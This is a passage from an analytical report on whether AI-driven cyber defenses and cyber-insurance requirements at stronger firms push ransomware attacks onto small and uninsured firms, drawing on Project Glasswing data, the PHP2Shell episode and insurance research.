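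Researchers would also need to count failed attacks, not just successful ones, to distinguish large firms that criminals avoid from those they keep failing to breach. Security companies record the attacks their products block, but mainly at organizations that pay for protection. Researchers could measure attempts on small and large firms in the same way by setting up decoy servers imitating both. If, after real large firms strengthened their defenses, attempts fell on the large-firm decoys and rose on the small-firm ones, criminals would probably have changed targets.

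Finally, researchers need to know how many firms there are of each size to turn victim counts into risks. Insurers come closest to having all this information, since they know how many clients they cover, how large those clients are and often which defenses they use.

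## Whether strong defenses protect those who did not buy them

Some AI defenses protect only the organization that buys them. A bank that uses AI to watch its own network may send attackers elsewhere. But when Microsoft uses AI to find and fix a flaw in Windows, attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs the fix, whether a bank or a dental practice. The effect of large organizations' defenses on everyone else therefore depends partly on how much of the work goes into shared software and how quickly the fixes reach its users.

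### How a fix spreads

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's first progress update, *Project Glasswing* (May 2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got the fixes without paying or doing anything. American drivers without Lojack benefited in a similar way from the trackers in other people's cars.

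Fixes take longer to spread when one program is built into many others. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a package of encryption code that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The code's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a device with the old code stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it. The Open Source Security Foundation's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) makes the point that one improvement can help many organizations at once, but only if it reaches the systems they run.

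### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Mythos before other companies released equally capable models. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic mostly chose organizations whose systems many others depend on, which favors fixes that protect many organizations over defenses that protect only one.

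By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't tell how many they fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their products without announcing each flaw. But one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, which is a sign of faster repair.

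More is known about open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved some of the May figures:

| Open-source software only | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
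| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes a flaw, some had probably made fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

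The 90-day period no longer explains much about the missing fixes, because it ended in August for the 1,596 reports made by May 22. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, 61% of the reports still had no known fix in November. Some were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early reports without checking them first, at maintainers' request.

The security company VulnCheck reports far fewer fixes, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, while the 629 also includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small part of what the models found.

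In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, paying customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by then. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two groups' flaws may not have been equally serious. But if this gap persists, AI will strengthen private defenses sooner than the software everyone shares.

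It is also unclear how many attacks the shared fixes prevent. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The others may never have interested criminals, or the fixes may have come in time. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Elze (2026) similarly cautions in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that most intruders use stolen passwords, phishing and already known flaws, and that fixing unknown flaws does little to stop them.

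### Providers that protect many small clients

Small firms can also get better protection through the companies that run their computers. ISACA, an association for IT security and audit professionals, suggests that small and medium organizations rely on cloud companies and managed service providers, which look after other firms' systems. These providers can spread the cost of defenses across their clients. If AI monitoring costs $500,000 a year and a provider has 5,000 clients, each client's share is $100 a year.

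Project Glasswing already includes some providers. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Fixing these flaws protects the small websites that use Cloudflare as well as the large ones.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another way to reach small clients. Security companies are building Mythos 5, a successor to the first model, into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers receive only the model's output, such as an alert or a suggested fix, and cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic has not yet published results from this work.

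One break-in at a provider can expose many clients at once, as happened in Japan in November 2026. A provider also protects only what it manages. A web host can update a dental practice's server, but it can't stop a receptionist from giving a password to a caller.

### What a published fix gives away

Because attackers study published fixes, organizations that update slowly may be in more danger after a fix is released than before, especially if nobody outside the software maker had known about the flaw. Elze expects AI to make slow updating more dangerous.

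Software makers try to reduce the danger by keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready, and sometimes by giving the fix to large users early. This secrecy is getting harder to keep. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an attack from public clues about a flaw. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so he wants them to write and release fixes faster.

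### The PHP emergency

This arrangement was tested on a large scale in October 2026. PHP is a free programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose language is known. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help show that attackers could take control of servers through flaws in PHP. The PHP Foundation then spent months coordinating with the largest web hosts so they would have fixes before the public release on October 21.

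Some attackers started days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the release. Whittaker suggests that the early attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

Few attempts seem to have worked at first. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. The American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on October 26 that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Corvin (2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* and attributes the breach to hackers linked to China. Alspach (2026) reports in *5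 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the mass break-ins many people feared had still not happened by October 27.

Early delivery to the big hosts probably helped protect many small websites whose owners did nothing, which is the kind of benefit the diffusion view predicts. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, and Whittaker warns that the next ones may be easier.

Two weeks after the release, nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Criminals may have broken into some of them unnoticed. Black Basta took about 75 days from first looking at a company to naming it. If these criminals take as long, their victims would not appear on leak sites until early January 2027. On December 3, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was an overreaction, but it is too soon to conclude that it was.

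The case provides little evidence about displacement. The best-documented victim had links to the US government, and spies do not choose victims the way ransomware affiliates do. Nobody has shown that attackers who failed at well-run hosts turned to servers that had not been updated. The attackers may have tried every server they could find from the start.

### Weak suppliers as a way into strong firms

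Large firms have a selfish reason to protect some small ones. A supplier may hold a large firm's data or have access to its network, so an intruder who can't break into a bank directly may get in through the company that services its computers. Developments Today, summarizing reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes the same danger between countries, because their payment systems and suppliers are connected.

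The incentive can be substantial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large firm has 50 suppliers with access to its network. Each supplier has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. One break-in in ten reaches the large firm and costs it $10 million. The firm's expected yearly loss through its suppliers is

**50 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $10 million = $1 million**

or $20,000 per supplier. If better protection halves a supplier's risk, it is worth $10,000 a year to the large firm. The supplier itself, which would lose $60,000 in a break-in, gains only $600. If the protection costs $5,000, the supplier won't buy it, but the large firm should be willing to pay.

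The large firm can also protect itself in ways that don't help the supplier. It can cut off the supplier's access, switch to a stronger supplier, or divide its own network, as Elze recommends, so that an intruder can't get far. ISACA expects companies to examine their suppliers' security more closely, but this helps a small supplier only if it leads to better protection. The incentive doesn't help a business that supplies nobody, such as a dental practice.

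### Who was left out in 2026

Few organizations had access to the best models at first. Most governments and central banks were not among Project Glasswing's early members, according to Developments Today. No organization in New Zealand was in the first group. The country's national cybersecurity agency got access in the June expansion, but B2B News points out that this did not help a business owner running an outdated system.

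In June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Mythos 5, even for organizations that already had it, Axios reported. The administration later allowed Anthropic to begin restoring the model to a limited group of government-approved organizations. It also asked OpenAI to release its new model GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. These restrictions affected both large and small companies, but they also showed foreign organizations that the US government could cut off their defenses.

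Access widened again in the following months. From August 21, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could scan their own code with Mythos 5. In October Anthropic opened a program for security professionals who qualify, with three levels of access. Many small firms have no security professionals on staff, and the model's price can also be an obstacle. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to the first Mythos model and $125 per million tokens of output.

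Still, even a free code scanner would be of little use to many small firms. A dental practice, for example, doesn't write software. It needs its software vendors to fix flaws and someone to install the updates, check the backups and notice intruders.

### Whether the basics are enough

The security experts Axios interviewed in June doubted that companies need the most advanced models. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said that firms without Mythos could find plenty of flaws in their code with cheaper models. Aisle, an AI security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently published flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, while Mythos found one. This comparison covers only one batch of flaws, and the result depends partly on how hard each company searched.

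Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC told Axios that companies should focus on fundamentals such as limiting who can see which data, managing accounts and fixing known flaws. Evidence from fall 2026 supports this advice, since Britain's NCSC found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw. Verizon's figures, which Axios cites, also support it. About a quarter of the incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited flaw, and better flaw finding alone would not have prevented most of the rest.

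But sufficient measures don't help firms that fail to take them, and Adamski added that many medium-sized companies lack the resources to keep up. The main disadvantage of organizations that lag behind is therefore probably that they lack people to do ordinary security work, not that they lack Mythos. AI will help them most if it does that work for them.

### Help for maintainers and small organizations

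Several programs try to extend AI defenses to those who can't pay for them, but much of the support goes to computing rather than people. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. In August it added $35 million in credits, partly for fixing flaws in widely used projects. Maintainers still have to check the fixes that AI writes.

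A free scanner that Anthropic opened to open-source projects on October 8 illustrates the problem. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Each rejected report took time the maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

Maintainers appear to fix more flaws when reports are checked first. Cornelißen's group, KIberschutz, also uses AI to search open-source software, but it verifies each flaw before contacting a maintainer and includes evidence in its report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. KIberschutz works on a far smaller scale and may choose more responsive projects, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

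Paying people has helped secure PHP. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded a 2024 audit, and follow-up work revealed early signs of one of the flaws. OpenSSF credits paid engineers with making the intensive repair work possible. But Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. OpenSSF wants funders to pay for testing and maintenance as well as for finding flaws.

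### The race between updates and attacks

Whether shared fixes help or harm the weakest users depends on how fast the slowest of them install a fix compared with how fast attackers exploit the flaw. If half of the remaining users install it every *h* days, the share still open after *t* days is

**2^(−t/h)**

As an invented example, suppose *h* is 3 days for firms with automatic updates and 60 days for firms that update by hand.

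| Time until attackers exploit the flaw | Automatic updates, still open | Updates by hand, still open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 71% |
| 7 days | 20% | 92% |
| 1 day | 79% | 99% |

Faster attackers remove most of the protection that automatic updates used to give. Firms that are slow to update lose less, because most of them were already exposed.

A fix can even leave slow firms worse off than no fix, depending on how likely attackers were to find the flaw without it. Suppose attackers exploit every published flaw after 30 days and break into every firm that has not installed the fix. If they had a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own, publishing the fix cuts the risk for firms with automatic updates from 20% to 0.1% but raises it for slow firms from 20% to 71%. If AI raises that chance to 90%, publishing the fix also lowers the risk for slow firms, from 90% to 71%.

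The example exaggerates the danger of publishing flaws, since attackers seem to ignore most of them. But it is plausible that different people will find the same flaw independently. Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it. Attackers can also find flaws this way, so secrecy is becoming a weaker protection for firms that patch slowly.

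Faster updates would help slow firms more reliably. If the share of slow firms still vulnerable halved every 10 days instead of every 60, only about 13% would be vulnerable after 30 days, and the fix would make them safer even if attackers had just a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own. Slow firms could also avoid attack if so few remained vulnerable that attacks were no longer profitable, as in Herley's model of scarce victims. But nearly 30 million PHP servers were still vulnerable after two weeks, so attackers had many targets left.

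## What cyber-insurance underwriting does to weak targets

A firm that is slow to install fixes may have an insurer even if it has no security staff. Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of an attack, such as lost income, lawyers, technical help and sometimes the ransom. Insurers lose money when their clients have poor security, so they have reason to demand improvements or refuse coverage. These decisions could make weak firms safer or leave them easy targets while others improve.

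### How an insurer decides whom to cover

For *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (2023), Mott, Turner and colleagues interviewed 65 people with experience of the British cyber-insurance market, including underwriters, brokers, ransomware negotiators and police. They heard from 31 more at a workshop in February 2022. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires to assess applicants. Many questions allowed only a yes or a no, so a company could truthfully answer yes and still have a problem. One company had installed detection software on all its machines but had never switched it from learning mode to blocking mode. Another had a backup system but had not made a backup for 18 months.

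Many insurers also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems. A scan is easy to run, but it reveals little about the inside of the network and can mislead. One company received a warning that it was at very high risk of ransomware because a scan had found a practice network it deliberately left open for training. A consultant's assessment would reveal more, but one incident responder put the cost at £15,000 or more, close to what most organizations pay for the policy.

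The insurer then decides which controls to require. The most common were a second login step, offline backups, regular updates, limits on remote access, software that detects and blocks intruders on individual computers, and a network divided into sections so that an intruder cannot reach everything.

Pricing used to be crude. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied American policies when the whole US market was worth about $2 billion a year in premiums. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes their summary. Many insurers charged a simple flat rate based on expected losses. Others adjusted it for revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated used answers about security. In the documents that insurers filed with regulators, 45% of pricing formulas ignored security altogether, according to Woods and Moore, in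 *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*

Ignoring security can drive away the safest clients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average claim costs $300,000 and the insurer adds 30% for expenses and profit. The yearly premium is

**chance of a claim × $300,000 × 1.3**

A well-protected firm with a 1% chance of a claim should pay $3,900, and a poorly protected one with a 3% chance should pay $11,700. An insurer that has equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart must charge both $7,800. Well-protected firms then pay twice what their risk justifies, so some go without insurance. The remaining clients are riskier on average, which pushes the price up further, a process economists call adverse selection. Insurers can avoid it by checking each firm's security, but then the poorly protected firm must pay the full $11,700 or is refused coverage.

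The policy also limits what the insurer will pay. It may set a lower maximum for ransomware, make the client bear a share of the loss, or exclude some causes, such as acts of war. Almost half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues examined excluded losses from extortion or ransom, though insurers wrote many of them before ransomware became common.

Insurers can keep scanning clients' systems after selling them a policy. Some underwriters told Mott and colleagues that they could give a client a deadline to fix a newly discovered flaw. A client who missed it would lose some or all cover for attacks through that flaw. This was still partly hypothetical in 2022, but it would give slow firms a financial reason to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

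### Underwriting in 2026

Cyber insurance became cheaper in 2026 even as attacks increased, according to an analysis by the credit-rating company Moody's reported in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026). *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that attacks were becoming cheaper to carry out while premiums were already under pressure. Underwriters estimate risk from past claims, which date from when attacks took more work, so their estimates may understate the future risk to small firms.

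Insurers also have to decide whether to treat AI-driven attacks differently from other attacks. In *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026), the head of cyber insurance at the insurer HSB argues for keeping them within ordinary cyber policies. Excluding them would be hard on small clients such as dental practices, which can rarely prove how an intruder worked.

Coverage under other policies is less clear. CyberCube, a company that models insurance risks, drew a grid of six kinds of AI-related events and 11 types of policy, in which each combination could be marked as covered, unclear or excluded. It left every square blank because the answer differs between insurers (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). A small firm that relies on a general business policy may therefore not know whether it has any protection.

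AI may also change which security controls insurers need to ask about. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reports that the insurer Coalition has warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as email and payment fraud become more frequent. Coalition benefits if firms worry about such attacks, since it sells cyber insurance. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, begins with an employee who joins a video call with what appears to be the chief executive of the parent company. Backups and a second login step would not stop an employee who has been fooled into sending money.

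### How insurers raised the floor

Insurers became much stricter after heavy ransomware losses from about 2020. By early 2022, participants in the study by Mott and colleagues reported that premiums had roughly doubled in a year while policies covered less. Underwriters recited similar lists of required controls from memory. One said insurers were trying to force minimum standards up to reduce losses.

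A firm that ignores a security vendor's advice may follow the same advice from an insurer, because it could lose its cover if it doesn't. Insurers also give clients access to lawyers, technical investigators and negotiators after an attack. That help matters most to small firms, which seldom have such people on staff.

The interviews are good evidence that insurers demanded more of their clients, but weaker evidence that those clients became safer, because many participants worked in insurance and the study did not measure security or count attacks before and after the change.

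### Who was left out

Some organizations could not buy enough cover, however good their security was. Brokers and underwriters named local government, education, healthcare, manufacturing, airlines and hospitality as difficult sectors. One broker said that finding cover for new clients in such sectors had been almost impossible over the previous year, even for the best protected. Refusing a whole sector also removes an incentive to improve security, because a hospital that insurers will reject anyway cannot get cover by installing better defenses.

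The stricter demands fell mainly on larger firms. Insurers asked the smallest firms few questions about security and, according to some participants, had not yet tightened the terms of off-the-shelf policies. A security specialist gave the example of a business with £500,000 in yearly revenue that pays £1,500 for a policy. If ransomware locks its computer, the insurer can send a new laptop. Insurers had little reason to inspect such a firm, so they neither excluded it nor did much to improve its security.

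Many firms have no cyber insurance. In a British government survey from 2022, 43% of businesses had some form of it. One insurance professional interviewed by Mott and colleagues personally estimated that the worldwide figure was below 15% and probably below 10%. The interviews do not show how many small firms applied and were refused. Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) describes a strong and growing market in which small and midsize businesses are slow to buy. Insurers have less reason to turn firms away when they are competing for clients, so in 2026 more small firms probably lack insurance because they never bought it than because insurers refused them.

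An uninsured firm can become a more attractive target if other firms improve their defenses, even though it is no easier to break into than before. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month on small firms, 60% of which are insured. As in the earlier example, each attempt costs $4,000 and has a 20% chance of yielding $60,000. Insurers now require controls that cut that chance to 10% at insured firms.

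| | Insured victims per month | Uninsured victims per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requirements | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| After, if attackers cannot tell firms apart | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| After, if attackers can tell firms apart | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If attackers can tell which firms are insured, they choose the uninsured ones, where an attempt earns $8,000 instead of $2,000. The requirements then protect insured firms without reducing the total number of victims.

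Whether insurers' security requirements push attacks onto uninsured firms depends partly on the control. An attacker who tries a stolen password and meets a second login step learns about it immediately and can try another firm, having lost little. The attacker would discover working backups much later. Login requirements are therefore more likely than backup requirements to shift attacks to uninsured firms.

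### Doubts about insurers as regulators

Woods and Moore doubted that insurers do much to improve security. They interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market with clients around the world, and reviewed earlier studies of policies and application forms.

They blame competition for part of the problem. Brokers, who arrange policies for clients, tend to choose the insurer with the easiest application. Insurers that ask hard questions therefore lose business to those that don't, and standards fall. Brokers also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for broad cover with few security requirements than for a cheaper policy with strict ones.

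Discounts are also too small to persuade many firms to improve their security. Most controls cost far more than they save in premiums, and insurers tend to judge an applicant's security as a whole instead of rewarding individual controls. Woods and Moore compare security discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which reward people who are already studying but persuade nobody to enroll. In the pricing example, a weak firm would save $7,800 a year by becoming well protected. If the protection costs $20,000 a year, the saving covers 39% of it.

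Insurers rarely use their contracts to punish bad security either. In one exception, an insurer refused to pay the hospital group Cottage Health, saying the group had used default settings and outdated systems despite stating otherwise in its application. Many in the industry thought the hospitals should have negotiated the terms behind the refusal out of the policy. Insurers also want a reputation for paying claims. Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance."

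Woods was more hopeful in the later *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, arguing that the old market rewarded the insurers that had the lowest prices and standards until ransomware made that approach unsustainable. Insurers that could judge risk accurately and steer clients toward better security then had room to compete. The interviews by Mott and colleagues support this account and partly address the objection about discounts. A firm may ignore a $7,800 saving but still add a second login step if it cannot get insurance without one.

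Falling premiums in 2026 may again lead insurers to relax their security requirements. Woods and Moore treated falling premiums in California, in data up to 2019, as a sign that insurers were offering more cover than firms wanted to buy. An insurer that needs clients will find it harder to insist on costly controls. However, clients' better security could also justify lower prices, so cheaper insurance does not prove that insurers have relaxed their requirements.

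Davis (2026), in *Cyber insurance holds steady as AI sharpens attack sophistication*, reports that brokers are taking on a larger role before underwriting begins. Brokers could raise security standards by helping small firms fix their problems before applying. They could also lower standards by finding the insurer with the shortest questionnaire, since a firm can then get insured without becoming any safer.

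### Which precautions work

Insurers should know better than anyone which controls prevent losses, since they can compare application forms with later claims, but much of this information stays private. According to Woods and Moore, a few insurers treat their claims data as a competitive advantage, and those insurers tend to have most of the data. They cite a study of 70 claims that mainly shows what insurers pay for, such as lawyers, rather than which controls would have prevented the losses.

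Some of the best evidence on controls comes from a survey instead. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used answers from 993 Israeli firms in 2020 and 2021. The government required firms to complete the survey, and 81% did. The analysis covered only firms that knew about official security guidance published in 2017. Researchers focused on six basic precautions:

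- strong passwords
- prompt updates
- two-factor authentication
- software that detects and responds to malware
- systems that their makers still support
- encryption of data, files and email

Because firms often buy protection after an attack, and likely targets buy more of it, the initial finding that firms with all six precautions had more incidents than others is misleading. Gandal and colleagues therefore compared firms that said they had fully implemented the 2017 guidance with firms that had not. They assumed that the first group had adopted more precautions before the survey period, and that implementing the guidance affected incidents only through those precautions.

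By this method, the six precautions lowered the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenue and did much of their business online. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 81 percentage points to an increase of about 5. Vigilant firms may also differ from other firms in ways the survey did not measure.

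The result does not carry over easily to small firms. The model subtracts the same 38 percentage points from every firm's risk, but only about 20% of small firms with low revenue and little online presence had an incident. "Incident" also includes attempts that security staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of affected firms reported harm. The study is therefore stronger evidence that basic precautions help than of how many insurance claims they prevent, and it cannot be used to rank individual precautions.

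More is known about backups. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks from 2019 to 2022 that victims had reported to the Dutch police or that one incident response company had handled. The share of victims who paid differed greatly with the state of their backups:

| Backups | Victims | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Could not restore the data | 78 | 58% |
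| Restored part of the data | 87 | 28% |
| Restored all the data | 122 | 11% |

A questionnaire that covers only whether a firm has backups groups useless, partly recoverable and fully recoverable backups together. Victims with useless backups paid the ransom most often, perhaps because firms with valuable data are more likely to make backups. After accounting for other differences, the researchers found that partly and fully recoverable backups both made payment less likely, though full recovery had a much larger effect.

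Insurers' own studies can add detail, but insurers have products to sell. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the insurer At-Bay in which off-site backups failed more often than other kinds. That finding contradicts common advice, including some of insurers' own requirements. Off-site backups may fail more often because firms find them harder to maintain.

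### What a fall in claims cannot show

Insurers can calculate the yearly risk of a claim for insured firms of each size. But uninsured firms do not make claims, so insurers cannot tell from these figures whether attacks have moved to them.

Suppose an insurer tightens its requirements and its claims fall from 40 to 20 a year. That drop doesn't show whether the attacks moved to uninsured firms, which suffered 60 a year before the change. If those firms now suffer 80, all the prevented attacks have moved to them. If they still suffer 60, none have, and if they suffer 50, the requirements have helped uninsured firms too.

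Claims can also fall when nobody's security has improved. Suppose an insurer has 4,000 clients and 40 claims a year, 20 of them from its 1,000 weakest clients. If it stops covering those 1,000, its claims fall by half and its claims rate drops from 1% to 0.67%, even though the firms it dropped are still being attacked and just no longer appear in its data.

Insurers could look for displacement by tracking the firms they reject. They already have these firms' applications and often scan results. They could keep scanning the firms and check whether their names later appear on leak sites. Displacement would be a likely explanation if attacks on rejected firms rose after insured firms strengthened their defenses, and rose more than attacks on similar firms in markets where insurers had not changed their rules.

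### Whose loss it is when an attack moves

An insurer gains when an attack moves from its client to a firm it does not cover, but gains little or nothing when the attack moves to another of its clients. Its incentive to prevent displacement therefore depends on how much of the economy it covers.

Suppose each successful attack costs the insurer $300,000, close to the $292,000 average ransomware claim in 2024 that Meurs and colleagues cite from Coalition. A new requirement stops one attack on a client, and the criminals attack another firm at random instead, causing the same loss.

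| | Insurer covering 10% of firms | Insurer covering 60% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on the original client | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected cost of the attack that moved | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| Insurer's net saving | $270,000 | $120,000 |
| Reduction in losses across all firms | $0 | $0 |

If enforcing the requirement costs the insurer $200,000 per diverted attack, the smaller insurer gains $70,000 per diverted attack and the larger one loses $80,000. The smaller insurer therefore pays to enforce a requirement that doesn't help victims as a group.

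The smaller insurer also has too little reason to pay for protection that helps everyone. Suppose a $500,000 repair to widely used software would prevent 10 attacks across the economy and save $3 million. An insurer covering 60% of firms would save $1.8 million and would pay for the repair alone, but one covering 10% would not, because it would save only $300,000.

Woods and Moore discuss a similar argument from economic theory, that an insurer is well placed to encourage precautions that also protect its other clients. None of the underwriters they interviewed mentioned it. One reason may be that even a leading insurer covers a small part of the economy. If 43% of firms have cyber insurance, an insurer with 60% of that market covers about 26% of all firms. Its expected cost from an attack that moves to another firm then falls from $180,000 to about $77,000. The cost falls further if attacks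 move mainly to weak firms that the insurer has refused to cover.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers, may have a stronger incentive to prevent displacement because one reinsurer can share in the losses of many companies. Insurers could also agree on common security standards, as payment card companies do, but Woods and Moore think this would probably break competition law. They also suggest that claims data could let a few insurers dominate the market. Those insurers would have more reason to prevent displacement, but their clients might pay more.

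### Insured victims pay larger ransoms

Insurance can also change how much criminals earn from an attack. In *Ransomware Economics*, 44% of insured victims paid a ransom, compared with 24% of uninsured ones. The average payment was €708,000 for insured victims and €133,000 for uninsured ones. Part of this gap comes from other differences, such as revenue and whether the criminals stole data. After accounting for these, Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims were no more likely to pay, but their payments were about 2.8 times as large.

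One explanation is that attackers look for the victim's insurance policy. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* summarizes Meurs's doctoral research on 453 attacks, which found that one of the first things intruders do is search for insurance documents, and that they demand more if they find a policy.

The 2025 study found that insured victims also received smaller discounts, and that insurance again did not predict whether victims paid. It draws on largely the same incidents as the earlier study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. Meurs and colleagues suggest that insurance can both encourage and discourage payment, because it may cover the ransom but also covers the income lost while a victim restores its systems without paying. They add that firms that depend more on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance,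 so some of the difference in ransom size may not be due to the policy.

If attackers discover a victim's insurance policy only after breaking in, it affects the ransom they demand but not their choice of victim. Some criminals say they choose insured victims in advance. According to Mott and colleagues, a member of the ransomware group REvil called insured firms some of the "tastiest morsels" and suggested hacking insurers first to find their clients. Criminals may exaggerate in interviews, but attackers have broken into insurers. A 2022 Sophos survey found that 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of other organizations. This could mean attackers prefer insured firms, or that some victims bought insurance after the attack.

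Larger ransoms could cancel the advantage that insured firms gain from better security. In the example with 100 attempts a month, required controls cut the success rate at insured firms from 20% to 10%, which made them less profitable to attack. If they also pay 2.8 times as much, or $168,000, an attempt on an insured firm earns

**0.10 × $168,000 − $4,000 = $12,800**

compared with $8,000 for an uninsured one. Attackers who could identify insured firms would now prefer them. The controls would have to cut the success rate to about 7% before both kinds of firm were equally profitable.

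Insurance could also expose uninsured firms to more attacks if criminals cannot tell which firms are insured. With 43% of small firms insured, an attempt earns about $10,100 on average, compared with $8,000 if none were. In an earlier example, attackers who could earn $10,000 elsewhere gave up when large firms strengthened their defenses. At $10,100 per attempt, they would keep attacking small firms, including uninsured ones. This calculation probably overstates the effect because it assumes that insurance causes the whole difference in ransom size.

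Meurs and colleagues propose that insurers offer higher limits for lost income than for ransoms, or make clients pay part of any ransom themselves. Either change would give victims more reason to refuse to pay, without leaving them to cover the whole cost of recovery. It would also be less likely than a second login step to send attackers to another firm, because most attackers would learn about the limit only after breaking in. If enough insurers did this, criminals would earn less from small firms overall, which would benefit uninsured firms too. But an insurer with a small market share would see little of that wider benefit and could lose clients to competitors that still cover ransoms in full.
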